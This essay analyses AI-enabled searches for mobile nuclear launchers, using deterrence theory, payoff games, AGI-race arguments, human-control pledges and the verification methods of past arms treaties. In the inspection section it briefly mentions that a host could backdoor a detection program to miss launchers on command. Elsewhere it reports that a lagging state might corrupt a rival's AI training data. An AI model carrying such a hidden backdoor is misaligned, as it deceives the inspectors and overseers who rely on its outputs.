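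A state could keep the tools and restrict how it uses them. It might use its detectors to find tanks but not connect them to nuclear targeting, or leave suspected nuclear launchers off the target lists in a conventional war. Such rules would reduce the risk of an accidental clash, but commanders could reverse them within hours, and a cautious rival would plan for that.

### Limiting the damage

Supporters of damage limitation want the United States to hunt its rivals' nuclear weapons even if it can never find them all, because they see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also believe the policy helps prevent war. As Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours, an enemy is more likely to believe American threats to escalate if it thinks the United States could limit the damage from retaliation.

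Many academics consider the policy dangerous as well as pointless. Each side's case depends on how far it believes hunting for a rival's nuclear weapons would reduce deaths in a war and how far it would raise the chance of one. As a rough example, suppose the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is 1 per cent and that it would kill 100 million of a country's people. The expected number of deaths is 1 million. If hunting could reduce the deaths in a war to 20 million, the expected number would fall to 200,000. But if fear of the hunt raised the chance of war to 5 per cent, the expected number would return to 1 million, and any higher chance would leave the country worse off than without the hunt.

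The calculation cannot settle the dispute because nobody knows either probability. It also leaves out deaths in other countries. But it does show that damage limitation can make sense even if it makes war somewhat more likely, and that a large enough reduction in deaths could justify a large increase in that risk.

The strongest argument against damage limitation is that the benefit may not last. If the hunter can destroy 80 per cent of its rival's launchers, the rival can restore the original number of survivors by building five times as many. The hunter would then face 100 million deaths again, from a rival that is more heavily armed and probably more nervous. Supporters can answer that the extra launchers cost the rival money it could have spent on conventional forces. That answer is more convincing if the hunter spends less on detection than the rival does on launchers.

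### Two beliefs about the rival

Much of the argument about restraint is about what the rival wants. Jervis contrasts two accounts of how conflicts start. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility and responds with threats. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state sees concessions as weakness and pushes until it causes a war. He associates the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, though he says neither war fits its model exactly.

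*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, sets out what each model implies. The table applies the contrast between the two models to AI that searches for missile launchers.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival wants | Mainly to be safe | To gain at others' expense |
| The mistake that leads to war | Threatening a frightened state and expecting it to behave better | Appeasing an aggressive state and expecting it to be satisfied |
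| How China's new silos look | Insurance against a disarming strike | Cover for an attack on Taiwan |
| What to do about hunting AI | Hold back and make sure the rival notices | Build it and make sure the rival notices |

Each model can be right about some states, so Jervis thinks the models' supporters disagree mostly about a particular rival's intentions. Governments have found intentions so hard to work out that they have sometimes asked the rival directly, as the United States asked Stalin shortly after the Second World War.

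A pattern of threats and responses does not show which model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s and ended with the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis thinks the threats mostly revealed an existing conflict of aims, even though the escalation looks like a spiral and misperceptions were common. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, which the United States would fight rather than accept. China's nuclear build-up is similarly ambiguous, since the available evidence fits a wish for safety about as well as a wish for freedom to act over Taiwan.

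Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. In 1950, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders took it as proof of unremitting hostility. If such errors are the more common kind, governments have a reason to lean towards restraint, but a government still can't tell from this whether it is overestimating or underestimating a particular rival's hostility.

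According to the MIT notes, concessions are riskier if the rival is strong, knows its demands are unreasonable, or can use what it gains to take more later. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches carries little of that last risk because it gives the rival nothing it can use. A promise to stop hunting for the rival's nuclear weapons is riskier because it makes them safer, whether the rival wants them for retaliation or as cover for aggression.

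Better understanding would not stop every spiral. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts caused by misperception, and uses "tragic spirals" for those caused by competition for security. AI that searches for launchers could easily cause a tragic spiral. Even if China were certain that the present American government would never attack, it might still worry about the next one, which would inherit the software.

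Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if a government has misjudged its rival, though he admits that neither officials nor academics have fully worked out how to design them. For nuclear-related AI, spending on a state's own decoys and quieter submarines is probably the closest to such a policy. It would make the state harder for an aggressive rival to disarm while giving a frightened rival little new to fear.

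### How much trust does restraint need?

The choice can be written as a simple game between two states. Each either holds back or "arms", meaning it searches for the other's nuclear forces. The numbers show how much a state values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is worth the most here because an exposed rival might do something dangerous. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the two choices have these average values:

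holding back = 4q

arming = 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Holding back is better only when 4q is more than 2 + q, so q, the chance that the rival also holds back, must be more than two thirds. A government that puts this chance at 60 per cent should therefore arm, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau that Jervis used in 1978. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. They all want the stag most, but a hunter will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay.

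Suppose instead that arming alone is worth 5, as it might be to a believer in damage limitation. Arming is then worth 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q from restraint even if the rival is certain to hold back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides arm and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if they held back.

Less dramatic changes matter too.

| Change to the first set of numbers | Chance of reciprocity needed |
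|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Mutual arming is worth 1, because an arms race is more dangerous than it seemed | 50% |
| Restraint alone is worth 1, because the state's own weapons are well hidden | 50% |
| Restraint alone is worth −4, because the state could lose its whole deterrent | 86% |
| Arming alone is worth 5 | Restraint never pays |

Jervis thought the main driver of the security dilemma was how much a state would lose if its rival exploited it, and the table shows why. A state with well-hidden weapons can cooperate when there is an even chance that its rival will too, while a state that might lose everything needs to be nearly certain. Better protection for weapons can therefore make it easier for states to hold back from hunting for each other's.

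These calculations assume that the rival's choice does not depend on what the state does. Suppose instead that the rival has a 60 per cent chance of holding back if the state also holds back, but only a 10 per cent chance if the state arms. Restraint is then worth 2.4 and arming 2.1. Even if arming while the rival holds back is worth 5, restraint is still worth more, at 2.4 against 2.3. But the rival can respond to the state's choice only if it has some idea of what the state is doing.

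Secrecy also matters when the game is repeated over years. Suppose arming alone is worth 5 a year, and the rival holds back until it catches the state arming, then arms permanently. If the rival takes one year to notice, the state does better by holding back as long as it values each year more than a third as much as the one before. That threshold rises to 80 per cent if the rival takes five years to notice, and to 90 per cent if it takes ten. Few governments are that patient, and a secret improvement in detection software might well go unnoticed for that long.

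### Does the same reasoning apply to racing for advanced AI?

Some recent arguments against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, depend on its effect on nuclear forces. Goldstein and Salib argue that the race matters less than nuclear deterrence. If deterrence survives AGI, the winner will not rule the world, because its rivals can still retaliate. If AGI threatens deterrence, nuclear powers will take desperate measures to preserve it. A weak state might even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and wreck the world's climate.

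This argument does not remove every reason to race. Goldstein and Salib accept that a country with AGI could win more proxy wars, because nobody would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over them. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A government might still want AGI for such conflicts.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways an AGI race could lead to nuclear war. Fast autonomous weapons might attack command centres or nuclear weapons, AI-based intelligence might reveal where nuclear weapons are, and quicker decisions might leave no time for a call on the hotline. A race would make these risks harder to manage because governments would have less time to calm crises or negotiate.

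Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a payoff table. They say supporters of racing value racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual racing at 2 and restraint alone at 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because a lead in AI may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these values, racing is still never the worse choice. It ties with restraint at 3 if the rival holds back, and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races.

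Their case therefore also depends heavily on the claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They offer some support for it. They wrote in 2025 that no real AGI race was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Declaring a race could therefore start one. The claim is easier to believe about AGI, which companies advertise, than about a secret program for finding missile launchers.

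### When one side is ahead

One state usually has better satellites and software than the other, unlike in the simple game, where the two are equals. Pimpale argues that the leading state has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only its rival, and that arms-control treaties have worked only when they burdened both sides equally.

Suppose the leader expects to do well in the competition, and so values mutual arming at 3.5 and mutual restraint at 3. If arming alone is worth 5 to it, arming always gives it at least 3.5, while restraint gives it at most 3. The leader would turn down the deal even if it trusted its rival completely, so promises and reassurance will not help.

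The laggard could offer something else. For example, China might accept a limit on its warheads in return for an American limit on radar satellites. If that made mutual restraint worth 4 to the United States, both sides would prefer the deal to an arms race, but the United States would still be tempted to cheat.

The leader may also be overestimating what an arms race is worth. Pimpale lists ways a laggard could try to close the gap, including disrupting the leader's supply chains, corrupting its training data and sabotaging the training of its AI systems. He thinks attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. All of these work only if the laggard acts early, so it has a reason to move before the leader is far ahead. If the laggard also adopted launch on warning, the leader could be ahead in technology but in more danger than before.

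A secure leader has less to fear from a broken agreement, which should make it easier for it to trust others. But others have less reason to trust it, because it would also lose less if cooperation collapsed. Jervis thought the best situation was when being cheated would do a state little harm but a long-term breakdown of cooperation would harm it greatly. The United States, with its well-hidden submarines, meets the first condition better than the second.

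How long the lead will last also affects what each side would accept. A leader that expects its rival to catch up has reason to agree to limits while it can still get something in return. The state that is behind may not want limits that would keep it there. A ban on hunting mobile launchers would suit China now, but a Chinese government that expected to have the better detection software in ten years might want the ban to expire before then.

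## What limits have states accepted, and can they be checked?

No government has promised to stop using AI to look for a rival's nuclear weapons. Several have promised to keep a person in charge of firing their own, but a confident state gives up almost nothing by doing so. None of these promises comes with inspections, and the last treaty that let Americans and Russians inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

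### Promises to keep people in charge

The most important promise came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control or say how either side would check it. Within weeks, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that managing AI in nuclear command would take more than this promise.

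China has since become vaguer. Saalman points out that China's November 2025 white paper refers to human control over "relevant weapon systems", a phrase China had used at the United Nations in 2021, and does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review was broader than the Lima sentence because it kept a person in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover a program that reports an incoming missile, or one that spots launchers leaving their garrison. Under the Lima wording, a president could decide on the basis of a report that nobody had checked. When Saalman wrote in February 2026, the Trump administration had not published its own posture review, so it is unclear how much of the 2022 policy survives.

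In 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. The February 2023 version recommended keeping a human in the loop for all nuclear decisions, but Washington left that clause out of the final text that November. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* describes the declaration as making this recommendation. China and India have endorsed neither the declaration nor the 2024 "Blueprint for Action", which came from a separate series of summits on responsible military AI and was endorsed by 63 countries.

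The UN General Assembly has passed two non-binding resolutions on the subject. In December 2024, about 160 states voted for a general resolution on military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later, about 115 states supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, more than 40 abstained, and the United States and Russia were among the few that opposed it. The United States had already endorsed human control jointly with China, so its opposition did not imply support for automated launch. But the nuclear powers were evidently less willing to accept a rule written by other states.

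### The end of New START and the Shenzhen summit

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and inspections did not resume before the treaty expired. Its expiry also ended a ban on interfering with the satellites that each side used to monitor the other's compliance.

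The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but according to Perry World House, its 2026 review conference ended in May without agreement on a final document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. It was the third review conference in a row to end without one.

The Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026 did not replace any of this. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains the full text, which has four points and does not mention AI. Only the last point concerns nuclear weapons. In it, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

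The three leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin said afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

Trump and Xi apparently did discuss military AI at their own meeting that day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed on two rules. People should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A drone that selected one lorry to attack without human involvement would break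 the first rule but perhaps not the second, which covers only major actions. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of the Lima statement, because an officer who presses a button whenever a program prompts him still counts as involved.

The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should always keep AI under human control, but he does not mention its military uses. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

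All these promises are about who decides. A program could find every launcher in China, assign a missile to each and put the plan in front of the president without breaking any of these promises, as long as the president gave the order. The promises also don't limit decoys, jamming or false data. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) concludes that no dedicated framework exists for the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. It calls for future talks to set red lines on how much and what kind of AI states may use in nuclear "and related systems". That phrase might be broad enough to include the satellites and software that search for launchers.

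### Why a limit on detection is hard to check

Nuclear inspectors usually have something to measure. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same in its canister. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, without opening the missile.

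Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show that AI lacks an instrument for predicting what a neural network will do. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a network do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train software to find each other's mobile launchers, and Chinese inspectors visited an American data centre to search for the forbidden program. The program might fit on a portable drive, so finding no copy in that building would not rule out copies elsewhere.

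Examining the permitted programs would not help much either, because a detector that finds tanks and lorries for conventional war could find launchers after some retraining. ARMOR retrained a car detector for a new street with only 780 labelled pictures. An agreement would have to ban nearly all military image recognition to rule this out, and neither country would accept that.

The inspectors might prefer to test a program by showing it pictures of launchers. Pictures from a parade would prove little, since the launchers are in full view. A convincing test would need pictures of launchers hidden as they would be in a war, which the American engineers lack. A dishonest host could also install a backdoor that made the program miss every launcher until its operators switched it back to normal.

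Satellites are much easier to check because other countries can track them from the ground. A treaty could limit how often they pass over a launcher's hiding places. Planet's 21 larger satellites pass over a target about six times a day, so a similar fleet of about 84 would pass once an hour on average. With an hour between passes, an attacker would need about 280 warheads for each launcher on open ground. A cap below 84 satellites would keep that number at 280 or more if the operators spaced the passes evenly.

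The satellites that a cap would limit also map floods, track ships and guide conventional forces. Companies own many of them, so a government at its limit could buy images from a Finnish or American firm. A cap would therefore have to include commercial and allied satellites, and it would probably also restrict the Chinese satellites used to find American warships. A cap on the number of satellites would not stop a state from replacing small radars with larger ones that image more ground on each pass.

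Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for an AI arms-control treaty, partly because the technology could change during negotiations. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits. Perry World House thinks people exaggerate the problem of rapid change. Militaries take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement could stay relevant longer than the commercial models it was based on. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies' standards and tests are partly public and a treaty could refer to them. These would help more with rules on testing and reliability than with a secret program for finding launchers.

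### Counting missiles without giving away their positions

A state that wants to prove it has only 100 mobile launchers faces an awkward choice. If it shows them a few at a time, its rival may suspect it of showing some twice. If it shows all 100 at once, it gives the rival a list of targets. If it shows none, the rival will probably assume there are more.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) avoided this problem by leaving out mobile launchers. Under the interim agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's silos and submarines with their own satellites, termed "national technical means" in the agreement. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The concealment ban covered only things the other side needed to see to check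 the agreement, so other camouflage was still allowed, and neither side had to change how it already built or repaired its weapons.

The rule caused arguments even over silos. In the 1970s, American workers put shelters over Minuteman silos to keep out the weather while they worked. Soviet officials complained that the shelters blocked the view, and the two governments discussed the complaint in a private commission set up under SALT for such disputes. The Americans later reduced the shelters' size by about half. In 2024, structures appeared over more than 30 Chinese silos at Yumen, again raising the question of whether they were for repair or concealment. China and the United States have no similar commission where they could discuss it.

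The United States had to follow the same rule when the Carter administration proposed in 1979 to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile. To satisfy SALT, engineers designed roof hatches that crews could open so that the Soviet Union could count the missiles by satellite. Crews would then close the hatches and shuffle the missiles, so the Soviet Union would know how many there were but no longer know which shelters held them. Ronald Reagan cancelled the scheme in 1981, before it was tested.

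The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, was the first to apply detailed rules to road-mobile launchers of intercontinental missiles, and it combined several ways to check compliance. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had already set such rules for launchers of missiles with shorter ranges, such as the SS-20.

| Rule in START I | What the other side learned | What the owner could keep secret |
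|---|---|---|
| Up to ten launchers share a home area of at most 5 km² | Where launchers are in peacetime | Little while they are at home |
| Each base has a surrounding deployment area of at most 125,000 km² | The region a launcher would normally use | Its position within the region |
| The owner reports transfers between bases | Which base has gained or lost launchers | The route and hiding places on the way |
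| The owner opens garage roofs within 12 hours of a request, up to seven times a year | How many launchers are at the chosen base | The rest of the force |
| Inspectors stay outside the missile factory at Votkinsk | How many missiles leave | Their later movements |
| Each mobile missile has its own identifying number | Whether inspectors have counted it before | Its position between inspections |
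| The owner can scatter launchers in a crisis and suspend most checks | How many are home once checks resume | Where they went |

If a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, one warhead could destroy all ten launchers in a home area, but covering a whole deployment area would take about 4,400 warheads. START I therefore made launchers easy to count in peacetime, when they were also easy to hit, and let the owner hide them when an attack seemed possible.

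The treaty kept the SALT rule against concealment but made an exception for "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" (an ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile). Crews could keep using nets and forests there, but they could not, for example, hide a new missile during its flight tests, when the other side needed to learn what kind it was.

### Which parts could work today?

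START I's most useful idea is that satellites can detect cheating without finding every launcher. If a state may keep launchers only in declared areas, a single launcher seen elsewhere without notice is evidence of a violation. Suppose a state keeps 20 secret launchers, each with a 5 per cent chance of being seen in a year. If the sightings are independent, a rival has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one in the first year and a more than 99 per cent chance over five years. The chance of seeing all 20 in the same year is practically zero, so satellites can be good enough to verify a treaty long before they are good enough to support a disarming strike.

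AI would improve those odds. Saalman cites a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could strengthen arms control by making reviews of nuclear arsenals more efficient. But the same improvement makes a disarming strike more feasible, so a treaty might need to limit satellites while leaving enough of them to verify compliance.

Monitoring at the factory gate carries over best, because inspectors can count the missiles a state makes without learning where it keeps them. If they record 80 missiles leaving a factory and watch the state destroy 30 old ones, its force has grown by at most 50, unless it has another factory. Monitoring works less well when a state has already built many missiles, as China has, because inspectors don't know how many left the factory before monitoring began. The United States and Russia would also have to restart monitoring, because New START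 did not keep the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk.

The open displays would be harder to copy now. In the 1990s they showed an analyst how many launchers were at one base, but today each display would also give the other side clear, correctly labelled pictures for training a detector. The owner could reduce this risk by showing launchers under a standard cover, with an inspector nearby to confirm what was underneath. It could also judge the risk small, because launchers at a base look different from those hidden in a forest.

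Encryption could help states check launchers that are away from their bases. Each week, the owner might give its rival an encrypted list of all its launchers' positions, which the rival could store but not read. If the rival's satellite saw a launcher, the owner would have to release the key to the entry for that place and time. If the owner had no such entry, it would be caught cheating. The other entries would stay secret, and the owner could not change the list later. The rival would still have to persuade the owner that nobody could break the encryption, which may be hard when AI is producing new results in cryptography.

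Home areas might be the hardest part for China to accept, because it would have to keep its launchers in known places in peacetime, where American forces could most easily destroy them. China already keeps most of its launchers there, so it might lose little at first. But it would give up its simplest way to make the force safer, which is to keep more launchers on the road all year. START I's crisis exception would help only if China had enough warning to use it.

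### What the current proposals would change

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes recommendations that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published for their governments in September 2026. Both take part in a US–China expert dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang would ban AI from independently attacking those systems or deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for very different amounts of automation.

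These rules would limit one way to disarm a rival, because an attack on nuclear command can stop retaliation without the attacker having to find any launchers. But they restrict only attacks that a machine starts, so a general could still order one. Compliance could be checked only after an attack, if at all, because the victim would have to trace the attack and then show that no person had authorised it. Both sides would gain from fewer accidents, and neither would have to give up a weapon. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

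Jiang's other proposal, a military hotline for AI incidents, has come closest to adoption. At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments' public statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give few details, and neither defines an incident. The White House statement also uses a different name for the technology, "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

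A hotline is easy to test, because either side can call and see whether the other answers. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. That is too slow for a missile, which arrives in less than an hour. The line might still be useful for slower problems, such as explaining a strange intrusion into a computer network before the other side blames the government for it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals "need a habit of talking", which a line used only in emergencies would not create.

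Perry World House's November 2026 paper starts from what Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. The organization has launched a project to find measures involving both AI and nuclear weapons, hoping that current concern about AI can revive nuclear diplomacy. This seems more promising than another attempt at a three-way reduction treaty, which China would refuse. However, governments may choose the measures that are easiest to accept, which usually do not restrict detection.

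A state can also check its own systems without waiting for a rival. The European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction* collects proposals for regular "fail-safe" reviews of nuclear safety and security, and for a self-assessment framework for new technology in nuclear command. Julia Berghofer, who wrote the proposal for fail-safe reviews, thinks France and Britain could start them alone or together. A rival would have to take most of the results on trust, but it would also benefit if a review found a fault that could have caused an accidental launch.

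The table compares these ideas with limits on satellites, software and mobile launchers. The last two columns are judgements.

| Proposal | What it would limit | How a rival could check | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch decisions by AI | Automated launch | Hardly at all from outside | Both sides |
| Only people may start cyberattacks on nuclear command | Attacks started by a machine | After an attack, if anyone can trace it | Both sides |
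| Hotline for AI incidents | Mistaken retaliation | Regular test calls | Both sides, if someone answers |
| Fail-safe reviews | Faults in a state's own systems | Published summaries, mostly on trust | The reviewing state, then its rivals |
| Cap on imaging satellites | How often launchers are in view | Tracking from the ground | States with mobile launchers |
| Ban on software that finds launchers | Recognition and tracking | No reliable method | States with mobile launchers |
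| START-style rules for launchers | Numbers and peacetime bases | Factory gates, displays and satellites | States worried about a rival's build-up |

The United States has no mobile launchers, so a cap on satellites would protect its rivals and leave it with less information. START-style rules would do roughly the reverse with China, because Beijing would have to declare how many launchers it had. A deal that traded one for the other would at least involve things that each side could count. It would probably need to include Russia, whose launchers the same satellites can photograph. It might leave out North Korea, which would then benefit from the cap without declaring anything.

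A ban on software is much further off. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms-control specialists on verification now, because inspectors have no software equivalent of the neutron detector they used to distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. Even if inspectors could determine what a network can do, they could check only the networks its owner chose to show them.
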